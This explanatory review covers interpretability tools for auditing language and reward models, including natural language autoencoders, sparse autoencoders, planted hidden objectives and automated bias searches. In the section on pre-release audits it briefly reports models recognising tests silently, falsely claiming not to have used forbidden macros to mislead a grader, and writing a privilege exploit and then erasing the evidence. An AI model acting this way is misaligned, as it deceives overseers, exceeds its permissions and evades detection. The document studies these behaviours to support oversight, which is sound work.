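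A better agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the best model available now, might close much of this gap. But the gap still means that evidence about a tool doesn't directly show how well an audit using it will work.

The scoring is also lenient. An agent that always makes ten guesses never reports that a model is clean, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents discover behaviours, but not how often they would wrongly flag a clean model.

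### Putting activations into words

One newer tool avoids having to interpret latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), resembles an SAE but represents the activation as a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latent strengths.

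Both parts start as copies of the model under audit. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's vector, and writes a description z. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ of h.

Training has two stages. At first, the verbaliser can't make sense of an activation and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and write down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours those with a low squared reconstruction error, as in an SAE, while the reconstructor learns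 to reduce the same error. The usual measure of success is

share of variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

This was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 game, with an AI agent as auditor. The agent won if it showed that the model had learned of its reward model's errors as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with an NLA but no training data won 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as an instance of known reward model biases. The SAE in the same test had a latent for chocolate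 in recipes but none for the idea connecting the behaviours.

This improves on Team 4's position, because the NLA's training text did not include the invented documents. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on them. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had located a relevant feature. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named individual biases but never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Even with the right layer, at least 85% of the audits missed the planted objective.

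Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than those that could search all the training data, because the agents with more data spent their time on the later stages of training. With the pretraining text alone, an ordinary search usually found the documents quickly, and the NLA added nothing.

### Errors in the descriptions

NLAs often make things up. One NLA's description of a couplet about a man and a carrot wrongly quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique from a 2026 research programme, quotes the accuracy of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 as 64% for claims about the theme of a text, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several tokens.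 These recommendations are based on claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is much harder to establish whether they also work for claims about a model's reasoning.

The underlying problem is that training rewards a description for identifying the activation, which it can do without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument in general terms, and there is some evidence for it. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from a similar method by Slava Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

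The most worrying result comes from the critique, which trained two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One began with ordinary summaries and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although only 0.7% of the second's claims were plausible. Even in the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. One likely reason false descriptions can score so well is that nearly all the descriptions correctly quote the last token of the text, which may be enough to rebuild most of the activation.

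The claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, even though it explained less of the variance (61%), so these figures shouldn't be applied to it directly. But they show that low reconstruction error is no evidence that an NLA's claims are true. Similarly, good reconstruction by an SAE is weak evidence that it has found the right features.

Some of these errors look fixable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a short final training stage in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but applying the penalty throughout training made the descriptions vague. Some kinds of useful information also peaked early in training and then declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026)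 instead trains descriptions to predict the range of activations compatible with them, which slows the growth of invented claims.

Omissions are a bigger problem than inventions for an auditor who wants to rule something out. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This suspicion appeared less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own text. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion left it out. If an NLA's descriptions don't mention flattery, that would therefore be poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

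### Audits of Claude models before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The foreign language appeared in the NLA descriptions long before the answer began, in one case before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language, perhaps because of faulty training examples. The researchers then found training examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

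The same method suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. NLA descriptions referred to an evaluation on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of tests for destructive actions, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had opted in to training. To check these rates, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more natural. The rates mostly moved in the expected direction. They are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure exactly how often the model was aware of being tested.

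In an audit of the later Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report another case, in which an early version of the model wrote an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs also showed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

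The language-switching case is the most convincing because the faulty data confirmed the explanation. The others are plausible but depend more on the NLA's account of what the model was doing. Nobody knows what else these models contained, so these cases can't provide a detection rate.

### Whether planted objectives are realistic

All the success rates above come from tests on planted behaviour, which might be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their documents stated the objective outright, whereas a real objective might never appear in the data. *AuditBench* adds that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a model's activations.

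Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method affects how easily a quirk can be found. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that nearly all models showed the quirk about equally often, then tried to find it with several tools. The results varied widely between planting methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original preference data, which is closer to how a real quirk would arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

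That suggests existing tests flatter the tools, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found an effect in the other direction. Planting a behaviour often damages a model, for example by making it repeat itself in conversation. Across 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study, the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were the final one, revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A damaged model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues suggest using DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

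new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A smaller q undoes more of the damage but also weakens the planted behaviour.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviours that models already had instead of planting them. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and had an AI agent predict which edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs had all helped in auditing games, but here none of them improved on reading the conversation alone.

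This is the strongest evidence that success on planted behaviour may not carry over. A reasonable reply is that the test is about cause and effect, and activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing raise this possibility after finding that none of their improvements helped an NLA detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The descriptions in the Karvonen study usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may need only those mentions. An NLA also helped to explain the Russian answers, which are a natural behaviour, but one success chosen from many audits can't offset a systematic null result.

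Planted objectives still seem worth using, mainly as a minimum standard. If a tool can't find an obviously planted behaviour in an otherwise normal model, there is little reason to rely on it for a subtler one. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, and the detection rate for planted objectives is probably higher than it would be for real ones.

It may be easier to make these tests realistic for reward models than for language models. Researchers could plant a preference for flattery by relabelling a small share of the training pairs so that the more flattering answer is marked as preferred, then check whether auditors who don't know about the change can find its effect on the score.

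## Tracing a reward model's score to its features

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours flattery can start from the score and work backwards to the features that produced it. This looks easier than auditing a language model, because a reward model outputs a single number, while a language model outputs one for every token in its vocabulary. The auditor can also read the reward direction w from the weights instead of searching for a direction that matters. The pairs of answers in the training data are also useful for comparisons.

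Only the last step is this simple. The layers below it are those of an ordinary language model, so the auditor still has to deal with incomplete feature dictionaries, doubtful feature labels and backup pathways.

### The score as a sum of latents

An SAE trained on the final activation h splits it into latents (each a strength f times a direction d), a constant vector c and an error e:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + e

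The score is w · h plus a constant b. Multiplying out gives

score = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · c + b + w · e

Each w · d is a latent's score weight, the number of points the score gains when that latent's activation rises by 1. Score weights are the same for every answer, so the auditor can calculate them for the whole dictionary without running the network.

For example, suppose that an answer scores 1.5, both constants contribute nothing, and three latents are active:

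| Latent | Activation | Score weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Unsupported claim | 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Praise of the user | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The latents explain 1.1 points, so the other 0.4 comes from what the dictionary missed. An auditor could truthfully report that the praise latent adds only 0.1, but the unexplained part is four times as large and might contain other kinds of praise.

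Comparing the answer with a version without praise helps to check this. Suppose the second version scores 1.1 and has the same latent activations, except that the praise latent is off. The other two latents then explain 1.0 points, and the error contributes 0.1. Praise raised the score by 0.4, of which 0.1 came through the praise latent and 0.3 through the error. The constants cancel in any such comparison.

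The decomposition is exact only for the activation that w multiplies. Most reward models rescale the activation before this step, by an amount that depends on its overall size. If the SAE describes the activation before rescaling, a change in one latent also slightly changes the contributions of all the others. For an SAE in the middle of the network, w · d can be badly misleading, because it leaves out what later layers do with the latent.

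### Penalising error along the reward direction

An SAE can reconstruct an activation well and still get the score wrong, because ordinary SAE training penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. Suppose h has 4,096 numbers, w has length 1, and the error has length 10. An error in a random direction typically changes the score by about 10/√4096, or 0.16 points, while an error along w changes it by 10 points.

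Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, add a term to the loss to correct this:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(w · h − w · ĥ)²

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, so the second pair of brackets contains w · e, the unexplained part of the score. In the example above, the new term would be λ × 0.16. If w has length 1 and λ is 9, an error along w is penalized ten times as much as an equally long error at right angles to it.

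This is a sensible change, but it makes a small unexplained part weaker evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for flattery, and flattering answers usually contain exclamation marks. Training can lower the penalty by tilting the exclamation-mark latent towards w. The sum then fits the score better, but it attributes the effect of flattery to exclamation marks.

Beigi and colleagues train the SAE on the final activation of a substitute reward model, because they assume that the auditor has only the language model before and after training, as when the real reward model is closed. To build the substitute, they take one answer to each prompt from the language model after training and four from the model before training, then train a new reward network to pick out the trained model's answer. In tests with five known reward models, the substitute agreed with the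 real one on 84–88% of pairs.

To find suspicious latents, they collect "hacked" answers, which score highly for a bad reason such as padding. They flag a latent if its average contribution to these answers' scores is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For a bias towards long answers, this test flagged 22 latents, which responded to things like restatements and unnecessary caveats. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged latents' total contribution detected hacked answers with an AUROC of 0.86–0.91, compared with 0.68–0.72 for the score itself.

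The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of a known problem, so it is poorly suited to finding an unknown one. The substitute can reveal only preferences that changed the language model's behaviour. If the real reward model gave high scores to a strange phrase that the language model never produced, the substitute would have no evidence from which to learn that preference.

### Contrasting chosen and rejected answers

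Early attempts to apply SAEs to learned rewards were small. In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained Pythia language models to write positive text, then looked for signs of the reward in the models' latents. In one experiment with film reviews, 21 of 50 latent descriptions from the trained model mentioned opinions or reviews of films. But 13 of 50 from the original model were also about sentiment in film reviews, probably because the labeller saw only film reviews. The researchers concluded that they couldn't show that the model had internalised the reward.

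By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Some latents lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text, and others raised it for "Thank you" and "No problem!" Removing a latent usually moved the score in the expected direction but often left much of the effect in place. For instance, an answer with a web address still scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris after the researchers removed the five most influential latents for web addresses.

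Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for latents related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers, and an SAE with 16,384 latents on activations three-quarters of the way through. At that depth w · d is unreliable, so they ranked each latent by how its activity differed between chosen and rejected answers:

s = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

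"Chosen" and "rejected" are the latent's total activations over all chosen and all rejected answers, and C is the average across latents of the sum of these two totals. C keeps rare latents from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a latent with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores 0.02.

GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top latents were to safety, and the final list contained 32 latents. On 500 random latents, its ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time. To test the list, the researchers used it to find the training pairs with the strongest safety contrast, swapped the labels of a small share of them, and trained new reward models. Safety performance fell substantially, while performance on ordinary chat barely changed.

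This is good evidence that the latents identify influential training data, but only indirect evidence about what drives the score, because neither the ranking nor the test changes a latent inside the reward model. The top-ranked latent's label is about harmful and discriminatory content, but its reported s is +0.59, so by the formula it was more active in the *chosen* answers. Safe answers may often name the harm they refuse to help with, or the reported figure may omit a minus sign. Either way, an auditor could not tell from the label whether the latent raises or lowers the score.

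Chosen and rejected answers also differ in many ways at once. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning and kept 1,000 with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. They then trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these solutions, hoping to find latents for good reasoning. They used the rewards only to sort the solutions, so this was not an audit of a reward model, but the same problem would arise in one.

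The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. It is near 0 when they overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. For good and bad solutions, it was 0.79 on the latents that best distinguished them, but 0.005 on all 16,384 latents. Choosing latents because they separate the groups, and then measuring separation on the same data, practically guarantees a high score. A general-purpose SAE for the same layer showed almost no separation.

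Much of the difference was also in whether the solution was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Three simple cues (length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning block) separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.70. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation largely reflects completeness rather than quality of reasoning. This is plausible, but the 0.70 is uncertain by 0.20 either way. A text classifier also did almost as well after they removed the words that signal a final answer (0.83, down from 0.84), so other differences in wording probably matter too.

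### Building the dictionary into the reward model

Instead of explaining a finished reward model, developers can build one whose score has no unexplained part. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, do this with a design called SARM. They train an SAE halfway through a language model, discard all the later layers, and calculate the score directly from the latents:

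score = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

They then freeze the SAE's encoder and train the weights v, along with the remaining language model layers, on ordinary preference pairs. In the version based on Llama 3 8B, about 192 of 65,536 latents are active for each answer. The score has no error term because it never uses the original activation.

The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so the SAE contributes more than extra capacity.

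The labels are less convincing. One latent with a positive weight is labelled "Ethical considerations", but one of its three example passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, labelled as derogatory and offensive, has a negative weight and is active on a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. If the first latent actually responds to stock closing lines, the model is rewarding a habit that an auditor would want to know about, and the label would mislead the auditor.

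An exact sum also doesn't rule out a preference for flattery, because the preference could be spread over dozens of latents with other names. It does make the preference easier to test for, since the auditor can add flattery to many answers and see exactly which terms account for the whole change in score. But the findings apply only to the SARM model and wouldn't show what a conventional reward model had learned from the same data.

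### Editing latents to change the score

A more direct test is to remove a latent and recalculate the score. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SteerRM* to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown, the formatting code for headings, lists and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with Markdown and one without, and looked for latents that were consistently much more active on the formatted version across pairs. Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3. They chose ten latents, set them to zero, and passed the SAE's edited reconstruction to the next layer.

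They tested this on six reward models with RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. The wrong answer has better formatting in Hard comparisons, the right answer does in Easy ones, and both have the same formatting in Normal ones.

| Average accuracy over six reward models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

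Sun and colleagues emphasise the 7.3-point gain on Hard comparisons. The gap between Easy and Hard is more useful to an auditor, since it should nearly vanish if style has no effect. It shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% remained. The ten latents clearly matter, but an auditor who had found only these would have missed most of the effect. The remaining gap may come from other latents, the SAE's error, or style differences other than Markdown.

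This kind of edit has two practical problems. The SAEs came from the original language model, and beyond layer 9 they reconstructed the reward models' activations poorly. Even in layers 0 to 9, replacing the activation with its reconstruction moved the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points before any latent was removed. It is cleaner to subtract only the latent's contribution, f × d, and leave the rest of the activation, including the reconstruction error, unchanged.

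Findings may not carry over between reward models. When Sun and colleagues applied latents found in one reward model to another, called Tulu, Tulu's accuracy on Easy comparisons fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. The two models share a base model and presumably have similar latents for formatting, but they seem to use those latents differently.

Sun and colleagues also argue that an SAE is necessary for this. For comparison, they calculated the average difference between the activations for formatted and plain answers, and subtracted it from every activation. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. In one model, accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy comparisons and rose to 81.5% on Hard ones, so the edit reversed the preference for formatting instead of removing it. This suggests the edit was too crude, but doesn't show that every edit without an SAE would fail.

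Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, got much better results with a simpler method. They calculate an average difference between two sets of answers, scale it to a direction p of length 1, and remove only the part of the final activation that lies along p. This is equivalent to changing the reward direction:

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h

The average score gap becomes exactly zero on the answers used to calculate p, so the method has to be tested on new answers. Across five reward models, it reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without a significant loss of general accuracy. Biases toward answers that agree with the user and toward particular language models' writing styles were harder to reduce. Fein and colleagues think a single direction doesn't capture these biases because they depend more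 on context.

A latent can also be a good predictor of a problem without causing it. For four reward models, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect rewordings that keep an answer's meaning but flip which answer the model prefers. On one dataset, classifiers using SAE latents were 92–95% accurate, while those using raw activations were 51–56% accurate.

This is surprising, since SAE probes seldom beat plain ones in the earlier tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. The input may explain the result, because the classifiers received only the absolute difference between the two answers on each coordinate. Dropping the sign probably loses little information for latents, which are never negative, but may lose a lot for raw activations.

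Suppressing the suspicious latents was much less successful. In one model, it restored the right preference in 44% of the reworded cases but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, so the model evidently also uses these latents for other purposes.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated shortcuts, so even a successful edit to one can push the language model being trained towards another. An auditor who removes a bias towards length, for example, should then measure flattery and unjustified confidence again.

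### Attribution and patching disagree

An auditor can also trace the score to parts of the network instead of latents. Every attention and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so the score is also a sum over blocks:

score = w · (token vectors) + w · (attention 1) + w · (MLP 1) + w · (attention 2) + …

This is a form of attribution, and it takes a few seconds per pair of answers. Nadaf (2026) applies it and several related methods to reward models in *reward-lens*, an open-source library released in April 2026. The library can also calculate the score weight of each SAE latent, although Nadaf hadn't yet run that experiment.

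Nadaf tested two open reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers. In both, attribution suggested that the last MLP matters most. It was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. (For ArmoRM the sum is only approximate. That model combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt, and Nadaf used the average of their directions as w.)

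Nadaf then checked attribution against patching. For each of the 64 blocks, the library replaced the block's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer and measured the change in score. If attribution identified the blocks that matter to the score, the two methods' rankings of the blocks should agree.

| Rank correlation between attribution and patching | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
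|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pair | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness pair | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety pair | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Attribution and patching did not agree. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points.

This result comes from one pair of answers per category, the first in each dataset. Six numbers from three pairs are enough to show that attribution *can* fail badly, but not how often it does. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation but still considers the overall conclusion robust.

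Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. Suppose that a block A normally adds 2 points, and that a later block B makes up any shortfall:

score = A + B, where B = max(0, 2 − A)

Normally A is 2 and B is 0, so attribution gives A all the credit. If the auditor patches A to 0, B rises to 2 and the score doesn't change. Both results are correct, because the points came from A but the score doesn't depend on A alone.

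Early blocks can produce the opposite disagreement without any redundancy. The first MLP may write almost nothing along w, so its direct contribution is close to zero, but its total effect is very large because every later block uses its output.

Redundancy cannot explain the most striking case, the last MLP, because no later block exists to make up for its loss. A more likely cause is how the library handles answers of different lengths. It patches only the positions that both answers have, whereas attribution covers only the final token. If the rejected answer is shorter, the final token of the preferred answer keeps its original activation. Patching the last MLP then cannot change the score, because no later attention block carries information from the earlier positions to the final token.

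The same mismatch may exaggerate the effect of early blocks. Patching the first MLP mixes the words of two answers that don't line up, which could turn the text into nonsense. The 30.3-point change is nearly five times the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in that category (6.4 points), so the patch probably did more than swap one answer's quality for the other's. A fairer test would use many pairs of equal-length answers, or patch only the final token when checking direct contributions.

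Projections of concept directions onto w need similar care. Nadaf calculated directions for several concepts and compared them with Skywork's reward direction. The cosine was 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging, although these are roughly opposites. Agreement had the highest cosine, 0.34, yet the model strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim in a separate test on two pairs of answers. The directions may share something unrelated to their labels, such as fluent writing, that the model rewards.

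Gradient-based attribution could narrow the gap with patching. The auditor multiplies the change in a block's output by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the final score is to small changes there, instead of projecting the output onto w. This includes effects that pass through later layers, although it can still miss a backup pathway like B. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared this method with patching in two models that control robots. The rank correlation was 0.97 in one model, but in the other, the estimate for one type of changed instruction had the wrong sign.

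An auditor should therefore check any quick estimate against real patches on the same reward model. Patching all 64 blocks took Nadaf about 30 minutes per pair on one A100 processor, so 100 pairs would take about two days.

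## Finding reward model biases by testing inputs

An auditor can also test a reward model without examining its internals, by listing biases it might have and measuring each one's effect on the score. This method doesn't require a dictionary of features or any assumption about how the network represents information. Its main weakness is that each test covers only the bias and the kinds of prompt that someone chose.

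### Scoring every one-token answer

When answers are very short, an auditor can test all of them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. That is about 128,000 answers for the models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

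Two small reward models from the same developer gave very different scores. The one based on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest and slurs and words about violence lowest. The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also scored terms for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear mainly in the rejected answers of safety training data.

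The comparison with people used data from a website where visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. Out of more than 7,000 topics, visitors ranked "Black people" at about 200, while the reward models ranked it at about 6,600 on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but the gap is very large. A typical reward model ordered about 64% of topic pairs the same way as the visitors, and two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. A bias found in one reward model is therefore only weak evidence about another.

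An exhaustive search supports a kind of absence claim that sampling cannot. In the small Gemma model, the search tested every one-token answer to this prompt, and none scores above about 4.6. Like the strongest of the four absence claims, this bound holds for every input in the set it covers, but that set is tiny.

Testing every answer is impractical even for answers of two tokens, since Gemma's vocabulary allows about 66 billion of them. Christian and colleagues therefore switched to a method from jailbreaking research, which repeatedly swaps tokens and uses the gradient to predict which swaps will raise the score. For the same model and prompt, it found an answer of at most three tokens, the word "LIFE" with some punctuation, that scored 9.4. This kind of search can find high-scoring answers but can't show that no others score higher.

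### Values inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the search with 54 prompts, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") or with communion, meaning relationships with others. On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts.

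The base models already differed in this way before any reward training. To see how important the difference was, Christian and colleagues compared a Gemma and a Llama model on every token that they share. If p is a token's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama, log(q/p) behaves like the reward that would have turned one model into the other. Very rare tokens can have huge ratios, so they weighted each token by its average probability:

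score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

Suppose a junk token has a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁸ in Llama. Its log ratio is 9.2, compared with 1.1 for a word with a probability of 0.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama. After weighting, the junk token scores about 0.00000005 and the word scores 0.44. Among about 85,500 tokens scored on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lower than everything except a formatting mark.

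They then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, and models based on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Two published reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

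This limits what an auditor can learn from the preference data alone. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracts written principles from such data, and Movva, Milli and colleagues, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), use SAEs to describe it. Developers could use methods like these to discover that the judges liked flattery before training a reward model. But if two reward models trained on identical data differ, no description of that data can explain why.

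### Known biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues, whose method removes a single direction from the final activation, first measured how biased five reward models were. Four were recent, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test for length bias used school maths problems with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. The older model was close to chance when the correct answer was short, but often picked the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. An auditor who checked only for a preference for long answers would have missed this.

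Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred wrong answers without a hedge to the same answers with one. To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggested answer, then added one to the user's message.

| Reward model | Favours the user's answer when it is wrong | Favours the user's answer when it is right |
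|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. DeBERTa's 63% may not come from deference alone, because the model also switched away from the right answer 40% of the time when the suggestion was correct. The AllenAI model looks much more like one that simply agrees with the user.

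Removing a direction worked reasonably well for length. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each prompt, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

The same correction failed for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage. The results for stated confidence were mixed. A good reward model should favour the label "confidence: high" on correct answers and "confidence: low" on wrong ones. Fully removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Skywork model based on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the one based on Llama. The Llama-based model's label preferences were already fairly sensible, and the correction removed useful information along with any bias.

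*BiasReducer* (2026) also edits the reward direction and works out which attributes need correcting for each new dataset. But it too begins with a predefined list of attributes, so someone still has to think of the bias first.

### Letting a language model propose the biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, leave most of that thinking to language models. They studied a leading open reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama. For a feature A, such as "ends with 'Hope this helps!'", they define bias strength as

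bias strength = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

where x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the score. A language model produces the two versions of each answer by making the smallest edit that adds the feature. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges which version is better. The feature counts as a bias if its bias strength is positive and the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time.

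The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model is given the answers with their scores and proposes features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, because it might then just list the well-known ones. After removing near-duplicates, the search tests up to 64 proposed features, keeps the most promising, and generates four variations on each. It repeats this for several rounds.

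Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, passed strict statistical tests and a manual check. On new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest discovery was a preference for three spaces between words, which came up in the topic of political opinions. The search got there in four steps:

| Feature | Bias strength | Judge prefers it |
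|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that kept only rewarded ones would have stopped at the start. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces. The investigation began because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. The preference appeared in most topics where users wanted ordinary conversational text.

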